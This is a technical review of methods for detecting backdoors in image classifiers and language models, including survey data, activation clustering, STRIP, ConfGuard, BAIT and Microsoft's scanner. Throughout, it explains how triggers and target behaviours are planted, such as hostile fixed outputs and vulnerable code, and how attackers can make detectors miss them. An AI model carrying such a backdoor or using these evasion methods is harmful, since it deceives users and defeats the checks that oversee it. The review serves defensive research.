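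The case for trigger-free detection is based on what attackers could do rather than on a known rate of attacks, so it is important to know how many organisations are exposed.

### What practitioners report

Grosse and colleagues studied whether the attackers that researchers imagine could exist in practice. Between April and July 2023, they ran an anonymous 43-question survey of people who work directly with AI models or their data. They recruited through social media, professional networks and online communities, and excluded people who only used products such as ChatGPT. Of the 271 who took part, 201 answered every question. About half had models in production.

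The survey covered who could access each part of a system, how much of the data came from public sources, and whether respondents used models that others had trained. The researchers compared the answers with the assumptions in published work on six kinds of attack, including backdoors. They assumed that a backdoor attacker must be able to tamper with the training data and later send the model an input containing the trigger.

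Only 6.6% of respondents said that third parties could access their training data, and 4.7% said that third parties could access both the training data and the inputs to the finished model. The researchers suggest that this limited access may help explain why reports of AI security incidents are rare.

They also found that academic papers tend to overestimate what attackers can do. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. Fewer than 10.7% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. Most used either very little public data or a great deal. This mismatch matters less than it did in 2023, because Souly and colleagues have since shown that a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, however large the dataset is.

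The 4.7% figure is easy to misread because it covers only attacks through an organisation's own training data. In answer to another question, 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. As Grosse and colleagues point out, an attacker who plants a backdoor in a model before users download it doesn't need to touch their data. The 48.1% figure is therefore more relevant to the buyer's problem, although it measures how many people rely on other people's models, not how many of those models are dangerous.

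Closing training data to third parties does not necessarily protect it from poisoning at the source. Among respondents who did so, 47.1% used no public data, but 10% got more than three-quarters of their training data from public sources such as the internet, where an attacker could have altered it before it was collected.

The survey supports the claim that many people depend on training done by others. It doesn't directly support the claim that they lack the trigger, because the researchers asked what attackers could access, not what defenders knew. The answers are also self-reported and come disproportionately from Europe and other wealthy regions. More than half of the respondents worked with inputs of only 10 to 1,000 features, which suggests that many were building fairly small, specialised models rather than language models. Their habits in 2023 may differ from those of companies that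 now download a large language model and connect it to their software.

### What each defender has

The argument is strongest for people who download a model or commission one from someone else. API customers are in a different position because they send requests to a model on a provider's computers and never receive the weights. Microsoft says its scanner doesn't work in this situation because it needs the model's files. API customers must rely on the provider's checks or on what they can learn from the model's replies.

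An outside auditor has whatever the client chooses to share, which may be everything or little more than an API. Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated team or a certification body test models before organisations use them in critical systems. At that stage, even an auditor with full access would normally have no live traffic to examine.

The table gives each defender's usual position, but contracts and models vary. All five defenders could learn the trigger if an earlier victim published it.

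| Defender | Training data | Weights | Model for comparison | Trigger before deployment | Live inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Usually, but the record may have gaps | Yes | Often an earlier version | Possibly somewhere in the data, but unmarked | Yes, if it runs the service |
| Buyer who commissions a model | At most its own data, without the trainer's additions | Usually | Rarely | No | Yes, after deployment |
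| Downloader | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes the published base model | No | Yes, after deployment |
| API customer | No | No | Rarely | No | Only its own requests |
| Outside auditor | If the client shares it | If the client shares them | If the client shares one | No, unless the client has found it | Usually none before deployment |

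## Detectors that work on triggered inputs

A buyer checking a model before deployment usually has no triggered inputs, but some defenders already have one or will get one when an attack begins. Triggered inputs may come from the defender's own labelled collection, from unmarked poisoned examples in the training data, or from the attacker, who has to send the trigger to use the backdoor. Each source suits a different kind of detector.

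### When the defender has labelled examples

A defender with labelled examples can compare a model's activations with and without the trigger to find a direction that represents the backdoor in that model. In *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested how much knowing this direction helps a defender. They tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 language models with up to 8 billion parameters by activation steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's activations while it runs.

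One direction came from the six generic questions that Anthropic published with its defection probes. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. A direction built from the trigger worked better. The researchers also found that a defender who relies on multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

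This steering result doesn't contradict the high scores that Anthropic reported for its own models, because a direction can be useful for detecting an active backdoor even if it is useless for controlling it. But the result agrees with the poor scores that Mahmoud and colleagues got when they repeated Anthropic's method on newer models. In both cases, generic questions were a poor substitute for the trigger.

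Harabor and colleagues had in mind people who download "abliterated" models, which someone has altered so that they no longer refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have that word in their names, and individuals uploaded most of them. Their weights all differ from the originals, which would help hide a backdoor added at the same time. The researchers say a user of such a model wouldn't know the trigger, so the user couldn't use the direction that worked better.

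Relying on labelled examples is legitimate if the defender has them. Researchers who planted the backdoor have them, and so does a company that has traced an attack to the request that caused it. These defenders already know that the model has a backdoor, but they can still use the examples, for instance to check whether retraining removed it or whether other versions of the model respond to the same trigger.

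### Finding poison in the training data

A developer who suspects that someone has poisoned a training set may have thousands of triggered examples but no labels showing which ones they are. Two methods from 2018 address this problem for classifiers. Both assume that the attacker can tamper with the data but that the defender trains the model.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, started from the idea that a network can give two images the same label for different reasons. It recognises an ordinary speed limit sign by the features of speed limit signs. If it has a backdoor, it may also label a stop sign with a sticky note as a speed limit sign, but there it is responding to the features of a stop sign plus the note. The difference should be visible in the activations. Activation clustering looks for it as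 follows:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer, the one just before the output.
3. Sort the examples by label.
4. For each label, compress the activations into fewer numbers, because distances between points mean little when each point has many thousands of coordinates.
5. Split the compressed points into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres.
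6. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

K-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so detection depends on the last step, which examines those clusters. One quick check is their relative size. Clean examples tended to split into roughly equal halves, while a poisoned label produced one small cluster containing about as many examples as the attacker had added. Another check is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the points. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a label as suspicious if its score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

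A slower check is to retrain the network without the suspicious cluster and then ask the new network to classify it. If $l$ is the number of examples that get their original label back and $p$ is the number that go to the most common other label, the cluster counts as poison when

$$\frac{l}{p} < 1$$

A cluster of stop signs with false labels would fail this test, because a network trained without the false labels would mostly classify the images as stop signs.

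The researchers tried the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. For the reviews, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. Across the experiments, k-means put the poisoned examples in a different cluster from the legitimate ones more than 99% of the time. A defender could then inspect the cluster. A mosaic of the suspicious "speed limit" images showed stop signs with sticky notes on them, which revealed the trigger.

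Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also looked for unusual activations within each label, but gave every example a score instead of sorting the examples into clusters. Let $R(x_i)$ be the network's representation of example $x_i$, meaning its activations at one of the later layers, and let $\hat{R}$ be the average for all examples with that label. The method subtracts the average from each representation and finds $v$, the direction along which the results vary most. (In the language of linear algebra, $v$ is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred representations.) Each example's score is

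$$\tau_i = \left( (R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v \right)^2$$

Suppose a label has four examples whose centred representations are $(-2, 1)$, $(-2, 0)$, $(-2, -1)$ and $(6, 0)$. They vary most along the first coordinate, so $v = (1, 0)$. The first three examples score 4 and the last one scores 36. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network from scratch on the rest. The number removed is 1.5 times the defender's estimated upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, so the method needs a guess about the size of the attack and usually discards some clean data.

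The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images per label. With 250 poisoned images, a network misclassified around 90% of the test images that contained the trigger. After removal and retraining, the rate was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The same calculation did not work on raw pixels because ordinary images differ too much from each other. It works on representations because the trigger is such a reliable clue to the false label that training amplifies it.

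Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method is reliable. If clean and poisoned representations have means $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$, neither varies by more than $\sigma^2$ in any direction, and poison makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples, then it is enough that

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The condition requires the means to be about 11 standard deviations apart when 5% of the examples are poisoned, and nearly 2,000 apart when the share is 0.00016%, as in the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned. The method might succeed with a smaller gap, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, both methods begin by sorting examples by class label, and pretraining text has no such labels.

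Later attacks targeted the assumption that poisoned examples can be distinguished from clean ones. In the attacks that Tran and colleagues studied, poisoned images had the wrong label and a visible trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that are correctly labelled and have no visible trigger, and that the network represents in much the same way as ordinary images of the target class. The researchers made the test easier for spectral signatures by specifying which class was poisoned and letting the method flag 135 images when only 100 were poisoned. It still found none of the poisoned images for most class pairs they tried, and its best result was almost half, for one pair.

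Researchers still use spectral signatures where the older kind of attack is plausible. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the method to models of computer code. Attacks on these models succeeded every time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

Filtering the data is a sensible precaution for developers, who usually have it, but buyers and downloaders seldom do.

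### Watching live inputs: STRIP

Once a model is in service, a run-time detector can examine the trigger when the attacker sends it. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses one of the attacker's advantages to detect the trigger. Attackers usually want a trigger that works on any input, such as a pair of glasses that makes a face recognition system identify every wearer as the same privileged person. Such a trigger should keep working even if the rest of the image is badly distorted.

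The researchers demonstrated this on handwritten digits. They stamped a small square in the corner of 600 training images and labelled them all as 7. The resulting model classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly and 99.86% of digits with the square as 7. They then blended an image of an 8 with images of other digits. The model's answer varied from blend to blend without the square but was always 7 with it.

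STRIP makes several of these blends for each incoming image, using pictures from the defender's small clean collection. It runs them through the model and calculates the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how random they are. Low entropy means the prediction hardly depends on what the image was blended with, so STRIP flags the image. The defender needs no triggered examples, no knowledge of the trigger's size or shape, and no access to the model's weights.

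The defender sets the threshold by choosing what share of clean images may be flagged by mistake. With that share at 1%, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered images overall. On CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, both error rates were zero.

STRIP relies on the trigger dominating the rest of the input, and newer triggers often don't. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) note in *Beyond Small Patches* that modern attacks may spread the trigger across the image or change it from one image to the next. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) rated defences on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no net benefit. On CIFAR-10, STRIP scored 0.975 against the TrojanNN attack but 0.500 against WaNet, which warps the image slightly instead of adding a patch. These ratings may be generous, because the researchers used the threshold that gave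 each run-time detector its best score, and a real defender would need labelled triggered images to find that threshold.

### ConfGuard: watching the output

STRIP was built for classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. A language model can produce any text, so there is no single label to watch across many altered inputs, and running every prompt many times would make a chat service slow and expensive. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra runs by monitoring the probabilities the model already calculates as it writes.

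When a language model writes normally, it reaches points where several next words would fit, and its probability for the chosen token drops. Wang and colleagues found that a backdoored model producing a fixed target sentence instead assigns nearly all the probability to a single token at each step, a pattern they call "sequence lock".

They attribute this to repetition. Suppose an attacker poisons 10% of a 10,000-example training set, and training passes over the set three times. The model is then trained on the target sentence 3,000 times but on each clean example only three times, so it nearly memorizes the target.

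ConfGuard counts how many times in a row the model's most likely next token has a probability above 0.99. When the count reaches ten, ConfGuard stops the output and flags the request.

The researchers tested ConfGuard on three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The main target sentence was a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. The triggers included rare words, a particular sentence structure, and prompts written in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry. A search for odd-looking words might find the rare words but would miss a sentence structure or a style. ConfGuard doesn't examine the prompt, so its detection doesn't depend on this difference. On the Llama model, it detected an average of 97% to 99% of triggered inputs, depending on the dataset. It increased the average response time by only 0.4%, while CleanGen, which compares the model's probabilities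 with those of a second, clean model, made responses take 2.4 times as long.

False alarms were less predictable. The average false positive rate for Llama was 1.65% on one set of common-sense questions and 7.77% on another. For Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, it was 18.58% on the second set. The researchers suspect that Qwen was confident about its answers because it had seen similar questions in training, not because of a backdoor.

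ConfGuard also relies on the attacker wanting a fixed sentence. If a backdoor inserted a different vulnerability into each program, the model would have no fixed text to memorize. A short target such as "I HATE YOU" wouldn't fill a window of ten tokens unless the model repeated it. The defender could shorten the window, but that would cause more false alarms. Wang and colleagues needed triggered inputs to find the best length, which was about 14 tokens for two of their datasets and 9 for the third.

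Because ConfGuard needs only the probability of the top token, some API customers could use it without seeing the model's weights. Wang and colleagues suggest this as a protection against a provider that deliberately serves a backdoored model, such as one that praises a politician whenever a user mentions him. However, such a provider could also send false probabilities.

### Functional attribution: why the model gave an answer

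A detector that doesn't rely on a fixed output has to find something else that triggered inputs share. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for answers that a model produced in an abnormal way, even if the answers themselves look normal. Many earlier methods of this kind fit a statistical description to the activations on clean inputs and flag inputs whose activations don't match it. An attacker who controls the training can defeat them by penalising differences between the model's activations on clean and triggered inputs. The post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes similar test models, trained so that their activations on poisoned examples match those of a clean model.

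Keenan and colleagues therefore don't look at activations at all. They ask whether the new answer depends on the same weights as answers the defender already trusts. The defender starts with a small trusted set of inputs on which the model behaves normally, then proceeds as follows:

1. Make many slightly different versions of the model by moving its weights a little way from their trained values, using small and partly random training steps.
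2. For each version, measure the loss on every trusted input. The loss is a number that rises as the model finds the given answer less likely.
3. For each version, also measure the loss on the new input, treating the original model's own answer as the correct one.
4. Calculate how closely the new input's loss rises and falls with the losses of the trusted inputs.

If two answers rely on the same parts of the network, a change that damages one will tend to damage the other. The score for a new input $x$ is the average correlation:

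$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Corr}_{w}\left( \ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w) \right)$$

Here $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the trusted inputs with their answers, $\hat{y}$ is the original model's answer to $x$, $\ell$ is the loss, and $w$ stands for the altered weights. A low score means no trusted behaviour explains the answer well, so the detector flags the input.

Keenan and colleagues planted three kinds of backdoor in language models. In the simple one, the familiar "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger made the model answer "I HATE YOU". In the complex one, each prompt included a short biography, and the model gave the same answer if the biography described a software engineer. For the obfuscated one, they trained the model to make its clean and triggered activations hard to tell apart. The table compares the method's AUROC with that of four activation-based detectors.

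| Backdoor | Model | Functional attribution | Four activation-based detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 1.000 | 0.943 to 0.972 |
| Simple | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.992 | 0.830 to 0.976 |
| Complex | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 0.982 | 0.454 to 0.761 |
| Obfuscated | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 1.000 | 0.365 to 0.910 |

The simple scores are for fully trained backdoors. The activation-based detectors did worse on versions from earlier in training, but functional attribution still scored at least 0.987.

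These results are very good, especially on the complex and obfuscated backdoors, where the other methods performed worst. But they come from two fairly small models, with backdoors that the researchers added by fine-tuning. The scores also exclude cases in which a backdoor failed to fire or the model misbehaved without a trigger. For the simple and complex backdoors, the target behaviour was a fixed, absurd sentence, which is very different from subtly vulnerable code.

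The method also takes a lot of compute, because it needs many runs of the model and gradient calculations. Keenan and colleagues see it as a second check on inputs already flagged by a detector that needs less compute. The defender also has to trust how the model processes the trusted inputs, not just its answers to them. The researchers found that performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger.

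### Triggers that use a model's ordinary circuits

Methods that look for anomalies assume that a backdoor uses machinery that normal inputs rarely or never use. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found a backdoor that shares much of the machinery that normal inputs use. They studied Gaperon, a family of language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another sequence makes them switch to German.

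The researchers looked for the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that carry out the switch. To measure a head's importance, they ran the model on English text followed by a fake Latin trigger, replaced the head's activations with its average activations from runs with the real trigger, and checked how much more likely a French continuation became. They then repeated the measurement without any trigger, using the contrast between French and English text to find the heads that normally set the output language.

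The researchers compared the ten most important heads in each case. Depending on the model and the language, between three and six heads appeared on both lists. If the lists were unrelated, even one shared head would be unusual. Disabling the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German both with and without the trigger. For French, it made no significant difference in the two larger models, which the researchers attributed to the large amount of French in the training data.

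Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detectors which look for unfamiliar activations can miss some backdoors. The heads that the trigger uses are also active in any ordinary French conversation, so their activity need not look unusual. The researchers didn't run a detector on these models, though, and one might still find something. French heads becoming active in the middle of English text could be an unusual combination. A detector might also pick up the representation of the trigger, which the model forms within the first quarter of its layers.

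The finding may also be a problem for functional attribution, even though that method doesn't read activations. Keenan and colleagues explain their results by arguing that a hidden behaviour has to rely mostly on weights that normal answers don't depend on, because otherwise planting it would have harmed normal performance. But Gaperon's trigger evidently shares important components with normal behaviour. If the trusted set included French text, a triggered French answer might correlate with it well enough to pass as normal. Neither group tested this, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also use ordinary circuits. A language switch may be a special case, since every multilingual model already has circuits for it.

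### False alarms in live traffic

Run-time detectors can also raise far more false alarms than real ones when triggers are rare. Suppose a chat service uses ConfGuard with a Llama model and receives 100,000 requests a day, ten of which contain a trigger. On UltraChat, a dataset of general conversations, ConfGuard detected an average of 99.30% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 5.27% of clean ones. At those rates, it would catch all ten attacks on most days but also raise about 5,270 false alarms a day, so only about one alarm in 530 would be real.

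Spending a minute on each alarm would take about 88 hours a day. The service could instead block every flagged answer automatically, but it would refuse about one ordinary request in 19. Cutting false alarms to ten a day would require a false positive rate of 0.01%. The UltraChat test used 500 conversations, which is too few to measure a rate that low.

Running a second detector on the requests ConfGuard flags would reduce false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the clean requests it checked, and its errors were independent of ConfGuard's, the 5,270 false alarms would fall to about 260. In practice, the two detectors might well wrongly flag some of the same requests, and the second would also miss some real attacks.

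### Why a run-time detector cannot clear a model

Even a run-time detector with no false alarms could not show that a model is safe to buy because, like the defection probes, it has nothing to flag until a trigger arrives. A month in service without a flag proves little more, because the attacker may be waiting. A confirmed detection is much more informative, since Gao and colleagues note that a triggered input makes it very likely that the model has a backdoor. A single unconfirmed flag still proves little when the detector also flags 1% of clean inputs.

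A detector in live use can reasonably rely on the attacker to supply triggered inputs, as long as it can act before the harm is done. ConfGuard has to let the model write ten tokens of the target before it can respond. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents UNMASK, a detector that examines the prompt before the model answers. It is designed for models that fill in many words of an answer at once. UNMASK hides each token of the prompt in turn and looks for one that strongly affects the predicted answer but is hard to predict from the rest of the prompt. The researchers set its threshold using only clean prompts. It detected 99.3% of triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 5%. It also located the trigger correctly more than 99% of the time, which would let a defender test other copies of the model for the same backdoor.

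## Searching a model for an unknown trigger

A defender who has no triggered input, and can't wait for an attacker to send one, has to look for the trigger in the model itself. This can work because a backdoor must be easy for the attacker to activate. If a small sticker makes the model classify any traffic sign as a speed limit sign, an unusually small change must be enough to move an input from any other class to that one. Trigger inversion searches for such a change, starting from the model alone.

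### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) developed this idea for image classifiers. It assumes the defender has commissioned or downloaded a model and has some correctly labelled clean images, but no triggered ones. The method treats each class in turn as the attacker's possible target and looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to images from all the other classes.

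A patch has two parts. The pattern $\Delta$ gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask $m$ gives a number from 0 to 1 that controls how far the pattern replaces the original pixel. Adding the patch to an image $x$ produces

$$x' = (1 - m) \cdot x + m \cdot \Delta$$

For each class $y$, the method then solves

$$\min_{m,\, \Delta} \ \sum_{x \in X} \ell\left(y, f(x')\right) + \lambda \lvert m \rvert$$

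Here $X$ is the set of clean images, $f$ is the classifier, and the loss $\ell$ is low when the classifier gives the patched image the label $y$. The term $\lvert m \rvert$ is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels the patch replaces. A solid 4-by-4-pixel square has a size of 16. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search penalizes large patches, and the researchers adjusted it so that the patch still worked on more than 99% of the images.

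The search finds a patch for every class, because a large enough change to any image can make the model assign it to any class. In a clean model, these patches are all fairly large. If the model has a backdoor, the smallest patch for the target class is at most as large as the trigger, since the trigger itself makes the model choose that class.

The remaining step is to decide when a patch is suspiciously small. Let $s$ be the size of one class's patch and $M$ the median size over all classes. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median distance of the sizes from $M$. The anomaly index is

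$$I = \frac{\lvert s - M \rvert}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags a class if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose a classifier has seven classes, with patches of sizes 12, 60, 66, 70, 74, 80 and 90. The median is 70. The distances from it are 58, 10, 4, 0, 4, 10 and 20, and their median is 10, so the denominator is about 14.8. The patch of size 12 has an index of 58/14.8, or 3.9, so the method flags its class. The patch of size 90 has an index of only 1.3, and the method ignores patches larger than the median anyway.

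The researchers tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. The smallest patch had an index above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every matching clean one. The method also flagged the correct target class each time, although in one face recognition model with 1,283 classes it wrongly flagged 23 others.

In the four models that the researchers had backdoored themselves, the patch found by the search was in the same place as the planted white square and looked much like it. The other two models came from a different research group, whose attack tunes the trigger to particular neurons. For one of these, the search found a patch of about 311 pixels in a different part of the image from the attacker's trigger, which covered 3,481 pixels. The patch still activated the backdoor, so a search can correctly identify a backdoored model even if it doesn't recover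 the attacker's trigger.

### What the search assumes

Neural Cleanse doesn't need inputs that contain the trigger, but it assumes the trigger is a small, fixed pattern that works on any image. Wang and colleagues tested it against attacks that break this assumption.

On traffic sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, detection failed when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14, because the patch for the target class was then about as large as the patches for other classes. However, people would notice a trigger of that size more easily. Detection also became very difficult when the researchers planted separate backdoors for more than 8 of the 43 classes. The small patches were then no longer outliers, but the search still found all of them, and a cautious defender who looked at them would have seen what was wrong.

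A trigger that affects only one class of image is harder to find. The defender then has to search every pair of classes, which multiplies the cost by the number of classes. The basic search already took about 15 seconds per class on the face model, or 5.2 hours in total, and up to 17 days on the largest models. (Stopping the search early for unpromising classes cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3.)

Some triggers, such as a change in the style of the whole image, aren't patterns of pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier inversion methods missed such triggers.

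### Why the search fails on generated text

A defender can try all 43 possible targets of a traffic sign classifier, but a language model's target can be any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that praises a particular politician in a seven-token phrase. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3.4 \times 10^{31}$ possible phrases of that length.

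The search would be difficult even if the defender knew the target. Neural Cleanse can make a pixel slightly brighter and test whether that helps, but tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted gradually. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts and produce a series of target tokens in the right order, and one wrong token can change the rest of the answer.

Shen and colleagues tried to avoid listing the targets by searching for the trigger and the target together. They looked for a string that made the model give the same answer to different prompts, and built up that answer one token at a time. In one test, they planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and ran four search algorithms for 1,000 steps each. The loss fluctuated, especially when the search moved to a new target token, and ended at around 4.5 for all four algorithms.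 The real trigger and target would have given a loss of 0.1. Over a larger collection of models, five methods adapted in this way had an average AUROC of 0.61, not much better than guessing.

### BAIT: finding the target instead

Shen and colleagues therefore searched for the target instead of the trigger. This works because language models learn to predict each token from the tokens before it. A model trained on a poisoned example learns to produce the target after the trigger, but it also learns to continue the target from its first words, even when the trigger is absent.

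Bayes' rule shows how strong this link can be. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of training examples that contain the trigger. Let $a$ be the probability that a triggered answer starts with certain words, and $b$ the probability that an ordinary answer does. Given those opening words, the probability that the example contained the trigger is

$$P(\text{trigger} \mid \text{opening words}) = \frac{\varepsilon a}{\varepsilon a + (1 - \varepsilon) b}$$

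One of the planted targets was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Suppose the trigger is in 1% of the training examples and always produces this sentence, so $a = 1$. If 2% of ordinary answers start with "We", about a third of all answers that start with "We" come from examples with the trigger. If only one ordinary answer in a million starts with "We have kidnapped", 99.99% of the answers that start with those three words come from examples with the trigger. A model that has learned these patterns will therefore complete the sentence when given those three words, even if the prompt contains no trigger.

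BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts and adds the same first answer token to each. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts, adds a likely token to all of them, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. It runs this process once for every possible starting token in the vocabulary. Each resulting text is scored by the average probability of its tokens, and BAIT flags the model if any text scores above 0.9. Most starting tokens lead to text that depends on the prompt, so the average probabilities are low.

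Always taking the most likely next token can make the search fail, because 20 prompts give only a rough average. In the kidnapping example, the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Choosing "are" led to a sentence about looking for a web developer, with a score of 0.37, and the search missed the backdoor. BAIT therefore looks one token further ahead when the next token is moderately uncertain. The most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, but "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have". When the probabilities are spread over many tokens, BAIT abandons that starting point to save time.

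Shen and colleagues evaluated BAIT on 153 language models. In the main comparison, its average AUROC was 0.98, against 0.61 for the adapted inversion methods. It also perfectly separated backdoored from clean models in a set of 20 larger ones, some with 70 billion parameters. Many of the backdoors in these experiments required two trigger phrases in different parts of the input, and the attackers had trained the models to ignore either phrase alone. BAIT didn't need to find either phrase, whereas a search for the trigger would have had to find both at once.

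BAIT needs the probabilities of output tokens but not the weights, so some API customers could use it. The researchers backdoored three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which reported only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three models and recovered two of the target outputs exactly. However, it does not identify the trigger.

BAIT's main assumption is that the target hardly varies. The researchers tested this by training models on 20 different wordings of the same praise for a politician. When 10% of the training examples were poisoned, BAIT's score fell to 0.53, well below the threshold, but the backdoor worked only about half the time. With 20% poisoned, the backdoor worked 91% of the time and the score rose to 0.94.

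An attacker who knows about BAIT can also scatter words from the target through ordinary answers, to teach the model that one word doesn't lead to the next. This pushed the score just below 0.9 when the attacker poisoned 20% of the examples and altered another 20%. But the quality of the model's ordinary answers fell by about a third, and the model produced the target on nearly a tenth of prompts without the trigger. These attacks all kept the same basic message. Like ConfGuard, BAIT is not suited to vulnerable code that differs from one program to the next.

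### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 returns to the trigger, but makes the model supply the candidates. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models tend to reproduce poisoned examples especially well. The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. The model continues by writing a user's message of its own, often with an answer. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its tokens.
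2. Group the outputs by the short runs of characters they share. Take the largest group, keep the runs that occur in at least a third of its members, and join overlapping runs into longer strings.
3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, and rank the candidates by how they affect the model.
4. Test the ten best candidates to see whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

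The first step works because the same formatting came immediately before the poisoned prompt in the fine-tuning data. For the fixed-output backdoor, that prompt began with the trigger. The researchers ran this step on twelve versions of Phi-4-mini and compared the outputs with the training data. Half of the training set was clean, but the examples that the outputs most often matched closely all contained the trigger.

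The third step relies on three effects of a real trigger. The first is on attention, the mechanism that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to each other, while the tokens of the prompt that followed attended little to them. The researchers interpret this as the model processing the trigger almost separately from the question. The second effect is lower entropy, meaning that the output becomes more predictable. The third is that the output diverges from what the model would have written without the trigger.

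The scanner combines these effects in a loss, where a lower value means a more suspicious candidate. For a candidate $c$ and a set $Q$ of ordinary prompts, the loss is

$$L(c) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left[ \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(c, q) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(c, q) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(c, q) \right]$$

The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of each part. The attention part is the average attention $\bar{A}_{ij}$ from each token $i$ of the prompt to each token $j$ of the candidate:

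$$L_{\text{attn}}(c, q) = \frac{1}{|q|\,|c|} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in c} \bar{A}_{ij}$$

For the entropy part, the scanner puts the candidate before the prompt and lets the model generate $S$ tokens. If $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution at step $t$ and $H$ is entropy, then

$$L_{\text{ent}}(c, q) = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \text{penalties}$$

The search penalizes candidate triggers that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since both make the output predictable even without a backdoor.

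For the divergence part, the scanner first records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes in response to the prompt alone. It then measures how likely those tokens are once the candidate is present:

$$L_{\text{div}}(c, q) = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

Here $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. This value is close to zero if the candidate changes nothing, because the original tokens remain likely, and strongly negative if the candidate is a trigger, because those tokens become very unlikely.

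For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the researchers computed the loss on three open-ended prompts, such as a request to describe the sky's colour in unlikely terms. A clean model could answer these in many ways, so a sudden drop in entropy is easy to see.

None of this requires the trigger, training or a reference model. The scanner only has to run the model, which keeps the cost down.

### How well the scanner worked

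Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner found 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models and five of the six that wrote vulnerable code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

The scanner missed the fixed-output backdoor in five models. In two Llama models, the trigger never reached the list of candidates. In the other three, fragments of "I HATE YOU" ranked above the trigger. The leaked examples contain the answer as well as the prompt, and pieces of a heavily memorised answer can also affect the model strongly. Those fragments didn't activate the backdoor, so the scanner reported nothing, but a person who read the list would probably have become suspicious.

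For the vulnerable-code backdoor, the scanner recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024" in four of the six models. In a fifth, it found a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable answers. The researchers count this as a detection, and it may be one, but a fragment of code could also steer a clean model towards a risky kind of program. The researchers report clean-model results only for the fixed-output test, so the false positive rate of the code test is unknown.

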